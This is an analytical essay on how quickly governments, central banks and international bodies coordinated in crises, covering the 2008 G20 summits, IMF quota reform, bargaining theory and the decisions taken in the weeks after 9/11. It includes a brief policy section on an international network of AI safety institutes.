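Several politicians have a claim to the idea. Sarkozy made his proposal at the United Nations on September 23. Two days later Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, gathered some of the leaders who were in New York, and by his account they agreed that the G8 was too small. The Conversation's *FactCheck* concludes that Kevin Rudd, the Australian prime minister, lobbied actively for a G20 summit, but American officials denied that he had influenced Bush. Bush later wrote that Sarkozy had urged him to hold a summit and that he himself had chosen the G20. With so many people pressing for a summit, some kind of summit would probably have happened anyway. But the United States chose the format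 as host, and it had previously resisted a broader group.

Countries still argued about seats, even though the summit used an existing list. Spain's prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, said that his country had the eighth-largest economy (the IMF and the World Bank ranked it twelfth by purchasing power). He won the support of Argentina, Britain and Spain's king. Washington at first offered only to let another European speak for Spain, according to Guebert (2008), in *G20 Economic Summit*. France, which had two seats because it was chairing the European Council, then gave one up, and Zapatero attended. The Netherlands also attended.

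African governments had less success. Guebert (2008) reports in *Plans for the First G20 Leaders Meeting* that seven heads of state asked Denis Sassou Nguesso, the president of the Republic of Congo, to represent them, although he had not been invited. South Africa remained the only African country at the summit.

None of this delayed the summit, because nobody reopened the basic list of members. The people who drew it up in 1999 had used no formal criteria, and South Africa had a seat while Spain, with a much larger economy, did not. But a new group would have had to agree on a membership rule before it could meet, and every country that narrowly missed out would have had a reason to contest the rule.

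### What the leaders agreed in Washington

The leaders spent one dinner, one morning and one lunch together. They agreed on a diagnosis of the crisis, on principles for regulating finance and on a work plan that Woods considers more detailed and practical than any G8 communiqué. They promised not to raise new trade barriers for 12 months and to seek a deal by the end of the year in the Doha round, the stalled global trade talks. They called for tax cuts or more government spending to support demand, but let each government decide the amounts. McCormick had told reporters three days earlier that countries were in such different positions that a common fiscal measure was very unlikely.

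The work plan set a deadline of March 31, 2009, for its most urgent items. Four working groups, each with one chair from a rich country and one from an emerging economy, prepared the next summit. Britain was due to chair the G20 in 2009, so its officials could organize the leaders' meeting and the ministers' meetings together. The finance ministers met near London in mid-March to narrow the remaining differences.

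The timing of the summits depended on the American political calendar. Josh Bolten, Bush's chief of staff, said the White House felt it could not wait until February to hold the first one. But Bush had only two months left in office, and Christine Lagarde, then the French finance minister, doubted that his government could honor any promises. Barack Obama, the president-elect, did not attend, though his advisers received detailed briefings. European governments wanted the second summit within 100 days of the first, but it took place after 138 days, ten weeks into Obama's presidency.

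### The $1.1 trillion

The London summit's best-known result was a program of support that its communiqué put at $1.1 trillion.

| Part of the London package | Amount | How much of it was new |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from governments to the IMF | $500 billion | Japan and the European Union had already promised about $200 billion |
| New IMF reserve assets for all members | $250 billion | New, but not a cost to national budgets |
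| Trade finance over two years | $250 billion | Largely credit and guarantees from existing national agencies and development banks |
| Extra lending by development banks | $100 billion | Loans that the banks would fund mainly by borrowing in the markets |

Japan had offered the IMF $100 billion in November 2008 and signed the agreement in February. European Union leaders had promised €75 billion, then worth about $100 billion, two weeks before the London summit. That leaves at most $300 billion, or 27 percent of the total, that governments newly promised to lend. They still had to work out where much of it would come from. The leaders also earmarked $6 billion for the poorest countries, partly from gold that the IMF had already decided to sell.

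The rest had some substance. The $250 billion in reserve assets consisted of special drawing rights (SDRs), which the IMF creates and credits to its members. Members can exchange them for dollars, euros or other major currencies. The IMF allocates SDRs in proportion to members' quotas, which also determine what each country pays in and most of its votes. Most of the new SDRs therefore went to rich countries that hardly needed them, but emerging and developing economies received about $100 billion.

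The SDRs reached members' accounts on August 28, 2009, 148 days after the London summit. Existing legal authority helped, because the IMF's governors could create SDRs by a vote, and American law let the Treasury vote for an allocation of this size without a new act of Congress. The loans needed more legislation. Congress authorized an American credit line of up to $100 billion in June 2009, and by September the G20 countries had pledged the full $500 billion.

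It is less clear how badly the IMF needed the money. In November 2008 McCormick said the IMF could lend about $200 billion and had used only a fairly small part of that. Having more money available could still reassure investors that a country in trouble would be able to borrow, even if the IMF never lent most of it.

### The trade pledge

In March 2009, about four months after the G20 leaders promised not to introduce new protectionist measures, the World Bank found that 17 of the group's members had done so. In London the leaders renewed the pledge and extended it to the end of 2010, but the G20 had no penalty for breaking it. Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy, then counted more than 100 further protectionist measures by G20 members in about five months, according to press reports that Woods cites.

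A count of measures can make compliance look worse than it was, since a small duty on one product counts the same as a tariff on all imports. Nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed. The World Trade Organization's rules helped, because they already capped most tariffs and allowed injured countries to retaliate. The pledge did not allow retaliation, but it may also have helped by giving ministers a reason to refuse industries that asked for protection. The Doha promise failed outright. Governments missed the deadline at the end of 2008, and in September 2009 the emerging economies were still asking to restart the talks.

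### Who planned the stimulus?

Brookings' *The economic and political case for coordinating fiscal stimulus* argues that the G20 prevented another depression. The IMF's forecast for world growth in 2009 fell from 3.8 percent to −1.3 percent within 12 months, and G20 leaders responded with what they called "the largest coordinated fiscal stimulus in history".

The timing of the Chinese and American stimulus programs casts doubt on whether they were coordinated. China announced its $586 billion program on November 9, 2008, six days before the leaders' first working session. Obama signed a $787 billion American program on February 17, 2009, six weeks before the London summit. The two programs totaled about $1.37 trillion, and both governments had strong domestic reasons for them. In China, factories were closing and officials feared unrest.

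Some governments may have announced their plans early so that they would have something to present at the coming summit. That would be an effect of the G20 even though the announcements came before the summit. This explains the timing of China's program more plausibly than its size.

The London summit was a better test because the United States and Britain asked other governments for more fiscal stimulus than those governments had planned. Germany and France refused, and the summit added no new national stimulus. The communiqué instead gave a total for the fiscal expansion already under way, $5 trillion by the end of 2010. That figure includes the automatic growth of deficits as a recession cuts tax revenue.

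### Seven years for the IMF's quotas

Emerging economies wanted more voting power in return for their money. According to Kirton, China indicated on November 7, 2008, that it would contribute more to the IMF and the World Bank if its voting power grew to match. In London the leaders promised to carry out a modest quota reform IMF members had negotiated in April 2008, and asked for a further review by January 2011. At their next summit, in Pittsburgh in September 2009, they agreed to shift at least 5 percent of quotas toward underrepresented countries, mainly emerging economies.

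The bargaining finished slightly early. G20 finance ministers settled the terms in October 2010, and the IMF's governors approved them on December 15. The deal doubled total quotas and moved more than 6 percent of them to emerging and developing economies.

The reform still had to be ratified. Part of it amended the IMF's charter, and such amendments need the consent of members with 85 percent of the votes. The United States had about 17 percent, enough to block it, and Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. In the meantime the G20 kept putting the reform on its agenda, and the Lowy Institute's *G20 rebutting some misconceptions* lists completing it among the group's planned results. The reform took effect on January 26, 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote and 2,689 days after Lehman's failure.

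The SDR allocation and the quota reform both went through the IMF and involved largely the same governments. The US Treasury could vote for the SDR allocation under its existing authority, but the quota reform needed a new law, and by then the crisis that might have made Congress act faster was over.

### Coordination or announcement

Truman defines coordination as an agreement between countries on policies that address a common problem and leave those countries better off. He thinks coordination after Lehman Brothers failed made each country's measures more effective, and that people underrate it. Even Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the American response, gave coordination only two paragraphs in a 129-page account of how they fought the crisis.

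Much of his case rests on October 2008, when the G7 agreed on its plan for banks and the central banks cut interest rates together, before the G20's leaders had met. By Kirton's account, the financial panic peaked around October 15, so a summit in mid-November came too late to stop it but not too late to limit the recession that followed.

Supporters of the summits also cite their effect on confidence. The Wilson Center's *International Cooperation in a Time of Transition* credits the leaders' joint statements with halting its fall. That claim is hard to test. American share prices reached their low on March 9, 2009, more than three weeks before the London summit. By then investors could see large stimulus programs and central bank purchases as well as preparations for the summit.

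The skeptical view is mostly right about the bank rescues and the stimulus, which governments planned at home or in smaller groups. It is less accurate about the IMF's money. No single country could have created the SDRs, and lenders were more willing to contribute when others did too. The deadline set by the London summit probably brought their pledges forward by months.

The leaders found it harder to agree once the danger had receded. When they met in Toronto in June 2010, the Americans still wanted to support growth, while the Europeans, alarmed by Greece's debts, wanted to cut deficits. The leaders endorsed both aims in their communiqué, and the New York Times, in a passage Woods quotes, wrote that they "were blessing their decision to go their own ways".

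## Why networks of officials coordinate faster than heads of government

In the fall of 2008, central banks agreed on dollar loans and paid them out within days. The G20's leaders took two months to meet, and the IMF reform they promised in 2009 took effect more than six years later. The central bankers were a network of officials, meaning specialists in different governments who deal with each other directly and regularly. Scholars have studied such networks for half a century, but mostly to find out how much influence they have, and few have measured how fast they act.

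### Governments that deal with each other in parts

*Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye 1974) challenged the habit of treating each state as a single actor. It examined how parts of different governments deal directly with each other without close guidance from cabinets or chief executives. Personal contacts among officials and quarrels between departments at home make such dealings easier. For example, a finance ministry may agree more with a foreign finance ministry than with its own country's defense ministry, and the two finance ministries can work together to get their way.

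Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on expertise, argued that governments get their ideas about what they want partly from "epistemic communities", networks of recognized experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a practical aim. Leaders who do not understand a problem cannot easily tell where their country's interest lies, and they often ask for help only when a crisis forces them to. If the experts advising several governments share a diagnosis, those governments may arrive at similar policies with little bargaining.

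The theory of epistemic communities fits central banks less well than one might expect. The collection distinguishes bank regulators from a true epistemic community. Haas concedes that earlier studies found the outcomes of technical negotiations to be much like those of ordinary power politics, because governments became less willing to coordinate once they saw the political drawbacks.

Slaughter (2004) makes the strongest claims for the speed of these networks in *A New World Order*. She argues that under traditional diplomacy, states first agree on a solution and then work out through domestic politics how to implement it. In a network, the officials who will have to act help to design the solution. They can only persuade one another, but each has real power at home. Slaughter admits that she could not test this systematically and had to generalize from clusters of examples.

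### Six possible causes

The simplest explanation is standing authority. An official who already has the power to lend or inspect can promise to do so the next day. Governments can also create this authority deliberately. Slaughter reports that when a foreign securities regulator lacks the powers it needs to cooperate with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the SEC generally asks it to obtain legislation granting them.

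Officials who share training can diagnose a crisis faster. The SEC trains hundreds of foreign regulators, and American competition officials have spent months or years working inside agencies from Poland to New Zealand. But officials with the same training can still disagree about whose problem a crisis is, as the Fed and the European Central Bank did for four months in 2007.

Officials who deal with each other repeatedly have reputations to protect. An official who misleads a foreign colleague this month will need that colleague's help next month, so officials can believe each other's informal warnings without waiting for proof.

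The number of participants matters most when everyone has to agree. Suppose each government has a 95 percent chance of agreeing within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree within the week is about 90 percent for two governments, 74 percent for six and 36 percent for twenty. The Fed avoided this problem by signing a separate agreement with each central bank, so that no partner could hold up the rest.

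Officials attract little publicity, so they can drop a demand without looking weak. The Fed's debate over which emerging economies deserved swap lines stayed private for five years. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, the Turkish government publicly rejected Khrushchev's proposed trade while Kennedy's advisers were still reading it.

Finally, officials often make decisions they can reverse. A central bank that regrets a 28-day loan can decline to renew it, so it does not have to foresee every consequence before agreeing.

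Swap lines had all six advantages at once, so their success cannot show which ones mattered, or whether central bankers would act quickly without them.

### Leaders also have to win at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other, and each must also win approval for the deal at home. That approval can be a formal vote in a legislature or the informal consent of a party, an army or an industry. Putnam calls the deals that would be approved at home a country's "win-set". Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

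Suppose two countries are negotiating how many inspections to hold each year. Country A's legislature will accept at most ten, and country B's insists on at least eight. The leaders can settle on eight, nine or ten. If A's legislature then lowers its limit to six, no deal is possible, even if the two leaders get on well.

A small win-set can also be useful. A leader who says parliament will never accept more than eight inspections may get eight, so leaders have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties at home. The other side then needs time to find out how much is true.

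Officials with standing authority have approval in advance. They may still need consent, as the Fed's staff did from its rate-setting committee in 2008, but that committee consisted of fellow specialists who could meet by telephone. Officials lose this advantage when they want to act outside their mandate, because they then need the legislature's approval, just as the president does.

### Why lasting deals take longer

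Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers a different explanation, unrelated to legislatures. He accepts the common view that agreements are easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. But he argues that this expectation also makes the terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

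In a simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, two governments can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each government's preferred deal is worth $2 million a day more to it than the other deal, for as long as the deal lasts. Every day without an agreement costs each government $10 million. Neither knows when the other will give in.

If the deal lasts 28 days, getting the better terms is worth $56 million. Waiting another day costs $10 million, so it makes sense only if the chance that the other side concedes that day is at least 10/56, or about 18 percent. Both sides would wait if the chance were higher and concede if it were lower, so the model's equilibrium is the point where each is indifferent between the two. Since either government may concede, the average delay is $56 million divided by twice the daily cost, or 2.8 days.

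| Length of the deal | Value of winning | Chance that a given side concedes on a given day | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | $56 million | 18 percent | 2.8 days |
| 10 years | $7.3 billion | 0.14 percent | 365 days |

The daily cost of having no deal is the same in both rows. Only the length of the agreement differs, yet the average delay rises from less than three days to a year.

In Fearon's full model, deals last indefinitely and states discount the future at a rate *r*. If *g* is the gap between the two deals and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of having no agreement, the average delay is

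*g* / (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*]).

In Fearon's example, *g* is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. The average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 percent. Halving the discount rate doubles the delay, because patient governments lose less by waiting.

These figures come from the slowest outcome the model allows. The model also has only two possible deals, so governments cannot compromise between them, as real negotiators often do. Fearon lists other reasons for delay, including complexity and the need to build coalitions at home. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and his example of a short-lived deal is an agreement among central bankers to steady a currency.

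The model also implies that governments will not bargain seriously over a deal that nobody could enforce. They may hold no talks, or quickly sign something vague. A fast agreement can therefore be a sign that neither side expects it to be enforced.

### Two attempts to measure speed

The best-known test of personal ties is Hardt's *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer* (2013). She measured how long four regional organizations took to launch 70 peace operations between 1991 and 2009, from the request (by the host country or the UN Security Council) to the start of work on the ground. In interviews, she also asked 50 of the ambassadors who approve such operations how often they talked to each other outside formal meetings.

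| Organization | Average months from request to start | Informal contacts per ambassador per week |
|---|---|---|
| African Union | 3.84 | 6.60 |
| Organization of American States | 4.28 | 6.20 |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.49 | 6.22 |
| European Union | 6.17 | 5.38 |

The European Union had the most money and was the slowest. Its ambassadors met formally every other day on average, which left them less time to socialize. About 91 percent of all ambassadors said friendships with colleagues significantly affected their decisions, and 85 percent said their most important negotiations happened informally. Hardt concludes that trust speeds up agreement.

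The evidence is suggestive but thin. If the European Union were really as fast as the others, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8 times in 100. The comparison also covers only four organizations, which differ in many other ways. The Global Observatory's *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times* (2014), a review of Hardt's later book *Time to React*, points out that she does not account for the type of operation. Approving a handful of civilian advisers is easier than approving a large armed force.

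The Global Observatory also objects that the book explains only how ambassadors decide, not how troops and equipment are found. But Hardt measures the time until the operation begins, which includes that work, so some of the European delay may have come from assembling people after the ambassadors had agreed. In *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman seek to explain the speed of United Nations missions by the incentives, capabilities and constraints of the countries that send soldiers.

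Hardt's study is evidence that ambassadors who know each other well may act sooner than those who do not, but it does not compare officials with leaders, because she interviewed no heads of state. Even the African Union's average of about 117 days is far longer than the median crisis in Chiba and Johnson's data, which lasted 70 days.

IMF lending provides a larger set of cases. The fund's staff negotiate a program with the borrowing government, the government sends the board a letter of intent, and the board votes. The wait between letter and vote varies considerably. *The power of having powerful friends* examines the negotiations before the letter, using the dates of staff visits for more than 700 loans agreed between 1985 and 2020. Some governments reached terms in a single two-week visit, while others needed several visits over months or years. The paper argues that borrowers with close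 ties to the fund's main shareholders get faster negotiations without making concessions on the loan's conditions in return.

Mody and Saravia, in *The Response Speed of the International Monetary Fund*, find that the IMF started programs sooner when the financial crisis was worse. Political links to the United States made a program more likely but sped it up mainly in major crises.

Governments sometimes had a reason to slow the IMF down. In the 1980s it often held back a loan until commercial banks had promised new money, and the large economies whose banks were owed the most had an interest in that arrangement. The IMF had money, specialist staff and standing authority, but its speed still depended partly on its most powerful members.

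### Officials and leaders in the same crisis

In 2008, the contrast in speed between officials and elected politicians was clearest in Washington. On September 29, the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. The same day, the Fed more than doubled the limit on its swap lines with other central banks. Congress passed a revised rescue on October 3.

Two weeks later, heads of government were acting almost as fast as central banks. Euro-area leaders agreed on October 12 to guarantee new bank debt, one day before the central banks removed the limits on dollar lending. Germany's parliament passed the national law on October 17. Fear had widened the range of agreements that each country would accept at home, and the leaders' agreement left each government free to design its own program, so the leaders had little to bargain over.

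In March 2020, the six central banks with standing swap lines eased the terms of those lines on a Sunday, and the G7's leaders met by video the next day. The G20's leaders did the same on March 26. Video removed most of the delay in assembling heads of government, but their economic promises still depended on national budgets, while the central banks could lend as soon as their operations desks opened.

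### The people or the task

Officials may look faster because governments give them easier work. Legislatures are most willing to hand over decisions that are technical, limited and unlikely to create obvious losers, and states are also likely to agree quickly on such decisions. A fairer comparison would measure how quickly roughly the same people coordinate on different tasks.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold. It proposed a major revision of those standards in June 1999 and agreed on the text in June 2004. During those five years, many of the same institutions arranged swap lines within days of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

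| | One-time or short-lived task | Lasting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | First dollar loan to the ECB, 2001: 1 day after the attacks | Basel capital standards: 5 years from proposal to agreed text |
| Leaders | Missiles in Cuba: under 6 days from Kennedy's first letter to Khrushchev's acceptance | IMF quota reform: over 6 years from promise to effect |

These are four selected cases, timed between different start and end points, but the differences between the columns are so large that the task probably matters more than the rank of the people doing it. This fits Fearon's argument, since capital standards affect competing banks' costs for years.

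Officials' position still gives them some advantage. A president usually cannot negotiate out of public view, and would have to learn details that a central banker already knows. On a task that both could perform, these advantages might save days, but they are unlikely to shorten a negotiation from five years to five days.

### The limits of networks

A network can do only what its members' mandates allow. In 2008, for example, central banks could not decide on their own to guarantee every bank's debts with public money. Slaughter accepts that networks will not replace armies or treasuries.

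Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, thinks that she expects too much of these networks even within their fields. In Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he urges caution about the claim that they can govern effectively across borders without a world government. A reply, Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), reduces his objection to the claim that members can ignore a network because it cannot force them to do anything they find unpalatable. It counters with achievements such as bank capital standards, accounting rules and the mutual recognition of drug regulation. Most of these were slow projects in which members could see a benefit, so they are weak evidence of what a network could do in a crisis that required one member to accept a serious loss.

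Keohane and Nye defined these contacts partly by the absence of close political control. That freedom helps officials act quickly, but it also creates an accountability problem, because a few officials can make choices with large political consequences before voters know about them. Slaughter replies that the members are at least public officials, whom citizens can hold to account as they do for domestic decisions. That is harder when officials decide jointly and each can blame the others.

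Speed can also make expert advice worse. In a study summarized in Changing Global Orders' *New article* (2026), Jan Eijking argues that rapid-response systems rely on standard procedures, large uniform datasets and experts already inside the institution. These systems react sooner, but fewer outsiders can challenge an overconfident diagnosis.

Networks also tend to form among governments that already get along. The Fed, for example, has never offered China a swap line. Broader networks exist, but their regular meetings do not guarantee that members will diagnose a problem the same way. The competition regulators' network had members from more than 65 countries by 2003, but Slaughter reports that their laws were converging on several models, including American, European and Asian ones.

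### What a network for AI would need

The nearest equivalent for AI is a group of government institutes that study and test advanced models. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent in Seoul in May 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Friendly governments therefore took six months to begin a voluntary research program. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

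The network's new name describes its work accurately. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, which could eventually give them a shared way to judge whether a model is dangerous. But they have had less time to build personal trust than central bankers, who have met regularly for generations, and the American institute lost its first director and changed its name within its first two years.

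The institutes' larger gap is in legal power. The founders created the network to share science, and joining it gave no institute the right to stop a company from training a model. The European Commission, a member, has enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act, but most of the institutes began as testing and research bodies. To act as quickly as central banks, they would need domestic legal authority before a crisis began. The SEC's practice of asking foreign partners to obtain legislation is a useful precedent, but that process is slow.

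An AI equivalent of a central bank swap line might be a power to order a 30-day hold on a training run, which would lapse unless the other governments reported similar holds. The short term would reduce the incentive to bargain over every detail but not remove it, because 30 days could be worth a great deal to whichever country was ahead, and governments would have to bargain again at each renewal.

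China was not a founding member of the network. In February 2025, Chinese research institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It is a coalition of existing bodies, so an American official who reached the right person there would still need to reach someone in the Chinese government with authority to act.

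## Collective action in the weeks after the September 11 attacks

On September 11, 2001, members of the terrorist network al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners, flew three of them into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, lived in Afghanistan under the protection of its Taliban government. Within weeks, governments had agreed on alliance commitments, military bases and new criminal laws, and central banks had agreed on dollar loans. The time from agreement to action ranged from an hour to more than two years.

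| Date (2001) | Days from the attacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 | 0 | Washington tells Moscow that its military alert is not aimed at Russia |
| September 12 | 1 | The UN Security Council passes resolution 1368; NATO invokes Article 5, with a condition |
| September 13 | 2 | Pakistan accepts seven American demands |
| September 14 | 3 | Australia invokes the ANZUS treaty |
| September 21 | 10 | Members of the Rio Treaty declare the attacks an attack on all American states |
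| September 28 | 17 | The Security Council passes resolution 1373 |
| October 2 | 21 | NATO drops its condition |
| October 4 | 23 | NATO agrees to eight American requests |
| October 7 | 26 | Uzbekistan signs a base agreement; the bombing of Afghanistan begins |
| October 30 | 49 | Financial officials issue rules on terrorist financing |
| December 11 | 91 | Italy, the last holdout, accepts the European arrest warrant |

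### The alert message to Moscow

About an hour after the plane hit the Pentagon, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld ordered American forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. According to the notes to "Wartime," a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, commanders heard the order on a conference call at 10:43 a.m. Vice President Dick Cheney asked Rumsfeld to check with President George W. Bush, and at 10:45 those on the call were told to hold off. The order was reinstated a minute later because Rumsfeld had consulted the Pentagon's directives and concluded that he could act on his own authority. He briefed Bush at 11:15.

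Russian commanders could have mistaken the US alert for preparations against Russia. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used his department's nuclear risk reduction center, which had its own line to the Russian defense ministry. His message gave the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia."

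The center was useful because it was in a different building from the damaged link and people were on duty at both ends. It also reached the right ministry. In January 1995, Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about an upcoming research rocket launch, but the notice never got to the officers watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

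Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also telephoned the White House on September 11. Bush was in the air, so Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, took the call in a bunker. Putin told her that Russian troops were not going on alert and were "standing down", according to the Southeast Missourian, an American newspaper. BreakingNews.ie reported the same day that Russia was putting troops on alert. Both accounts could be true if Russian forces raised their readiness in the first hours and then lowered it. Bush and Putin spoke for five minutes the next morning, and the White House's *Telcon with Russian President Putin* (2001) records Bush thanking him for being the first leader to call.

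Nobody can say how Moscow would have reacted without Armitage's message. Relations were fairly good in 2001, and Russian leaders could see on television why American forces were on alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who think highly of the center, concede there is little public evidence that it has prevented an escalation.

### How NATO decided in about a day

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. The alliance had never invoked it. Its 19 members only had to decide whether the article applied. They did not have to negotiate how each would be required to help the United States, because the treaty leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary".

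The United States had not asked its NATO allies to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective defense clause. Buckley, then the NATO official in charge of defense planning and operations, first heard the idea on the afternoon of the attacks from the Canadian ambassador, David Wright, who was promising his American colleague the allies' support (Buckley 2006). No government had requested a draft, but NATO's staff write most of its texts, and that evening Buckley and two colleagues worked through the objections. They decided that an airliner counted as a weapon because the hijackers had used it as a missile. To distinguish the attacks from the domestic terrorism that several allies lived with, they chose two tests, the scale of the attack and whether someone abroad had directed it. They also looked for language the allies had already approved and found a passage condemning terrorism from their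 1999 summit.

The second test, whether the attack came from abroad, was awkward because no one yet knew who had sent the hijackers. Robertson (2011), in *Being NATO's Secretary General on 9/11*, recalls that the ambassadors had in mind the Oklahoma City bombing, which an American had carried out. Buckley's group solved the problem by writing that the attack would fall under Article 5 "if it is determined that this attack was directed from abroad". This allowed the allies to commit themselves at once and leave the evidence for later.

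Lord Robertson, the secretary general, received the draft at about 7:30 a.m. on September 12 and had it sent to the Americans. Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, backed it before the ambassadors met, which must have made it harder for any ally to refuse.

Accounts differ on how much resistance there was. Buckley remembers that almost everyone was ready to approve the draft, but a small group wanted legal assurance that each ally would remain free to decide what help was necessary and that NATO could not launch a joint operation without a further decision. The alliance's lawyer confirmed both points in a memorandum that day. According to NATO (2016), Robertson remembers a harder fight, with a five-and-a-half-hour meeting and many calls to capitals. The American ambassador, Nicholas Burns, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that every allied mission he contacted was supportive,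 although Denmark had to consult its parliament. The encyclopedia article *2001 NATO Article 5 contingency* lists Germany, Belgium, Norway and the Netherlands as hesitant, but Buckley names no countries.

The final statement came out less than 16 hours after the draft left Buckley's office and at most about 33 hours after the first plane struck. The draft had not changed significantly. On October 2 an American official, Frank Taylor, briefed the allies on the evidence against al-Qaeda, and Robertson announced that the condition had been met. NATO (2001) published the news the same day.

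### How little the alliance did at first

The Americans did not plan to fight through NATO. When Armitage visited its headquarters days after the attacks, he said he had not come "to ask for anything", according to NATO (2006). The same article attributes this partly to American memories of the 1999 air war over Kosovo, and partly to the alliance's limited means against terrorists. Two weeks after the vote, Buckley was in the room when Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told the allies that the mission would determine the coalition, meaning that Washington would choose its partners for each task.

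On October 4 the allies approved eight modest measures, which Robertson announced in *Statement to the Press* (Robertson 2001). They included sharing more intelligence, opening airspace and ports, and guarding American facilities. In October NATO also sent ships to the eastern Mediterranean and radar aircraft to patrol American skies, which freed American planes for Afghanistan. Individual allies, Britain above all, joined the fighting under American command. NATO did not take over the international force in Afghanistan until August 2003, 699 days after the attacks.

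Buckley rejects the criticism that the allies should not have promised support that Washington barely used. He argues that they did everything the United States asked and that their later work in Afghanistan grew out of that solidarity. He may be right about the politics, but as a measure of speed, the vote shows only how fast allies can promise support when each decides what the promise means.

Members of the other two alliances also invoked their treaties within ten days of the attacks. Australia's cabinet invoked ANZUS, its 1951 treaty with the United States and New Zealand, after three days. Prime Minister John Howard had been in Washington when the attacks happened. Brazil proposed invoking the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defense pact covering much of the Americas, and the members' foreign ministers agreed on September 21. Two weeks before that meeting, Mexico's president had announced that his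 country would leave the pact, which he considered obsolete. Australia sent special forces to Afghanistan, but the Rio Treaty led to no joint military operation there.

### Bases near Afghanistan

On the evening of September 11, Rumsfeld warned that major strikes could take up to 60 days to assemble. The 9/11 Commission found that the general in charge, Tommy Franks, had no ready plan for destroying al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Because Afghanistan is landlocked, he also needed access to nearby countries.

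Pakistan agreed fastest. On September 13, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage gave its ambassador and its visiting intelligence chief seven demands, including landing rights and an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban. Secretary of State Colin Powell reported that afternoon that President Pervez Musharraf had accepted all of them. The demands were closer to an ultimatum than to bargaining. Bush's advisers had concluded the same day that Pakistan would be at risk if it refused to help. Musharraf told the American embassy that his decision would hurt his standing at home and that he needed to show Pakistanis some benefit.

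Uzbekistan, which borders Afghanistan, took much longer, and its offer shrank. On September 17 its foreign minister promised "all possible forms of cooperation", but by October 1 it was offering only airspace, for humanitarian and security purposes (RFE/RL, *Central Asia Report*, 2001). On October 5, after meeting Rumsfeld, President Islam Karimov offered one airfield, for search-and-rescue and humanitarian flights only. The Taliban were threatening to attack any neighbor that helped the Americans, and Karimov wanted guarantees. He got some in the agreement his government signed on October 7, an hour before the air campaign began (Nichol, *Uzbekistan's Closure of the Airbase at Karshi-Khanabad*, 2005). The Uzbeks also privately allowed some special operations missions, which Karimov's public terms excluded.

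Russia also had an informal say. According to TIME, Tajik and Uzbek leaders offered their facilities, then withdrew the offer under pressure from Moscow until Putin decided to cooperate. When asked on October 5 whether he had consulted Putin, Karimov pointed to Putin's statement that Russia had agreed to the access (International Information Programs, *Secretary Rumsfeld Press Conference with President of Uzbekistan*, 2001). Tajikistan opened its airspace the day after the bombing started. The United States did not have most of the basing it wanted until the end of October, after what the Commission calls "arduous effort". Uzbekistan evicted the Americans in 2005, after they criticized its government for killing protesters.

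### Seventeen days to bind every state

On September 12, the Security Council passed Resolution 1368, which condemned the attacks and affirmed the right of self-defense without naming an attacker. Resolution 1373, passed on September 28, went much further by obliging every UN member to freeze terrorists' assets, make it a crime to fund them, deny them shelter, tighten border controls and help other countries' investigators. Council members negotiated the text in private before they met to vote. The UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001) records that the meeting opened at 9:55 p.m., all 15 members voted in favor by show of hands, and it closed at 10:00.

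Governments normally create duties like these by treaty, which each can decline to join. The Security Council could impose them without a new treaty because UN members had already agreed, under the Charter, to carry out its decisions on threats to peace.

The Security Council also had existing texts to work from. The United States drafted the resolution, and its ambassador, John Negroponte, acknowledged that it drew heavily on measures the UN had already approved (Aita 2001, *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism*). The most important source was a 1999 treaty against the financing of terrorism. Only four countries had ratified it by the time of the attacks, and it needed 22 to take effect. The Council made the treaty's central provisions binding on all 189 UN members, though it only called on them to join the treaty itself. *Before and After* (Rostow 2002) adds that the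 Council had been dealing with terrorism for years. In 1999, for example, it had ordered states to freeze the Taliban's assets.

Even Rostow, who was the American mission's lawyer, doubts that the Council could have passed a similar resolution a few weeks later. The members also left out the hardest question, how to define terrorism, so each government applies its own definition when it carries out Resolution 1373. This omission made agreement easier, but it also let governments call their political opponents terrorists, a danger that the UN's human rights office raised.

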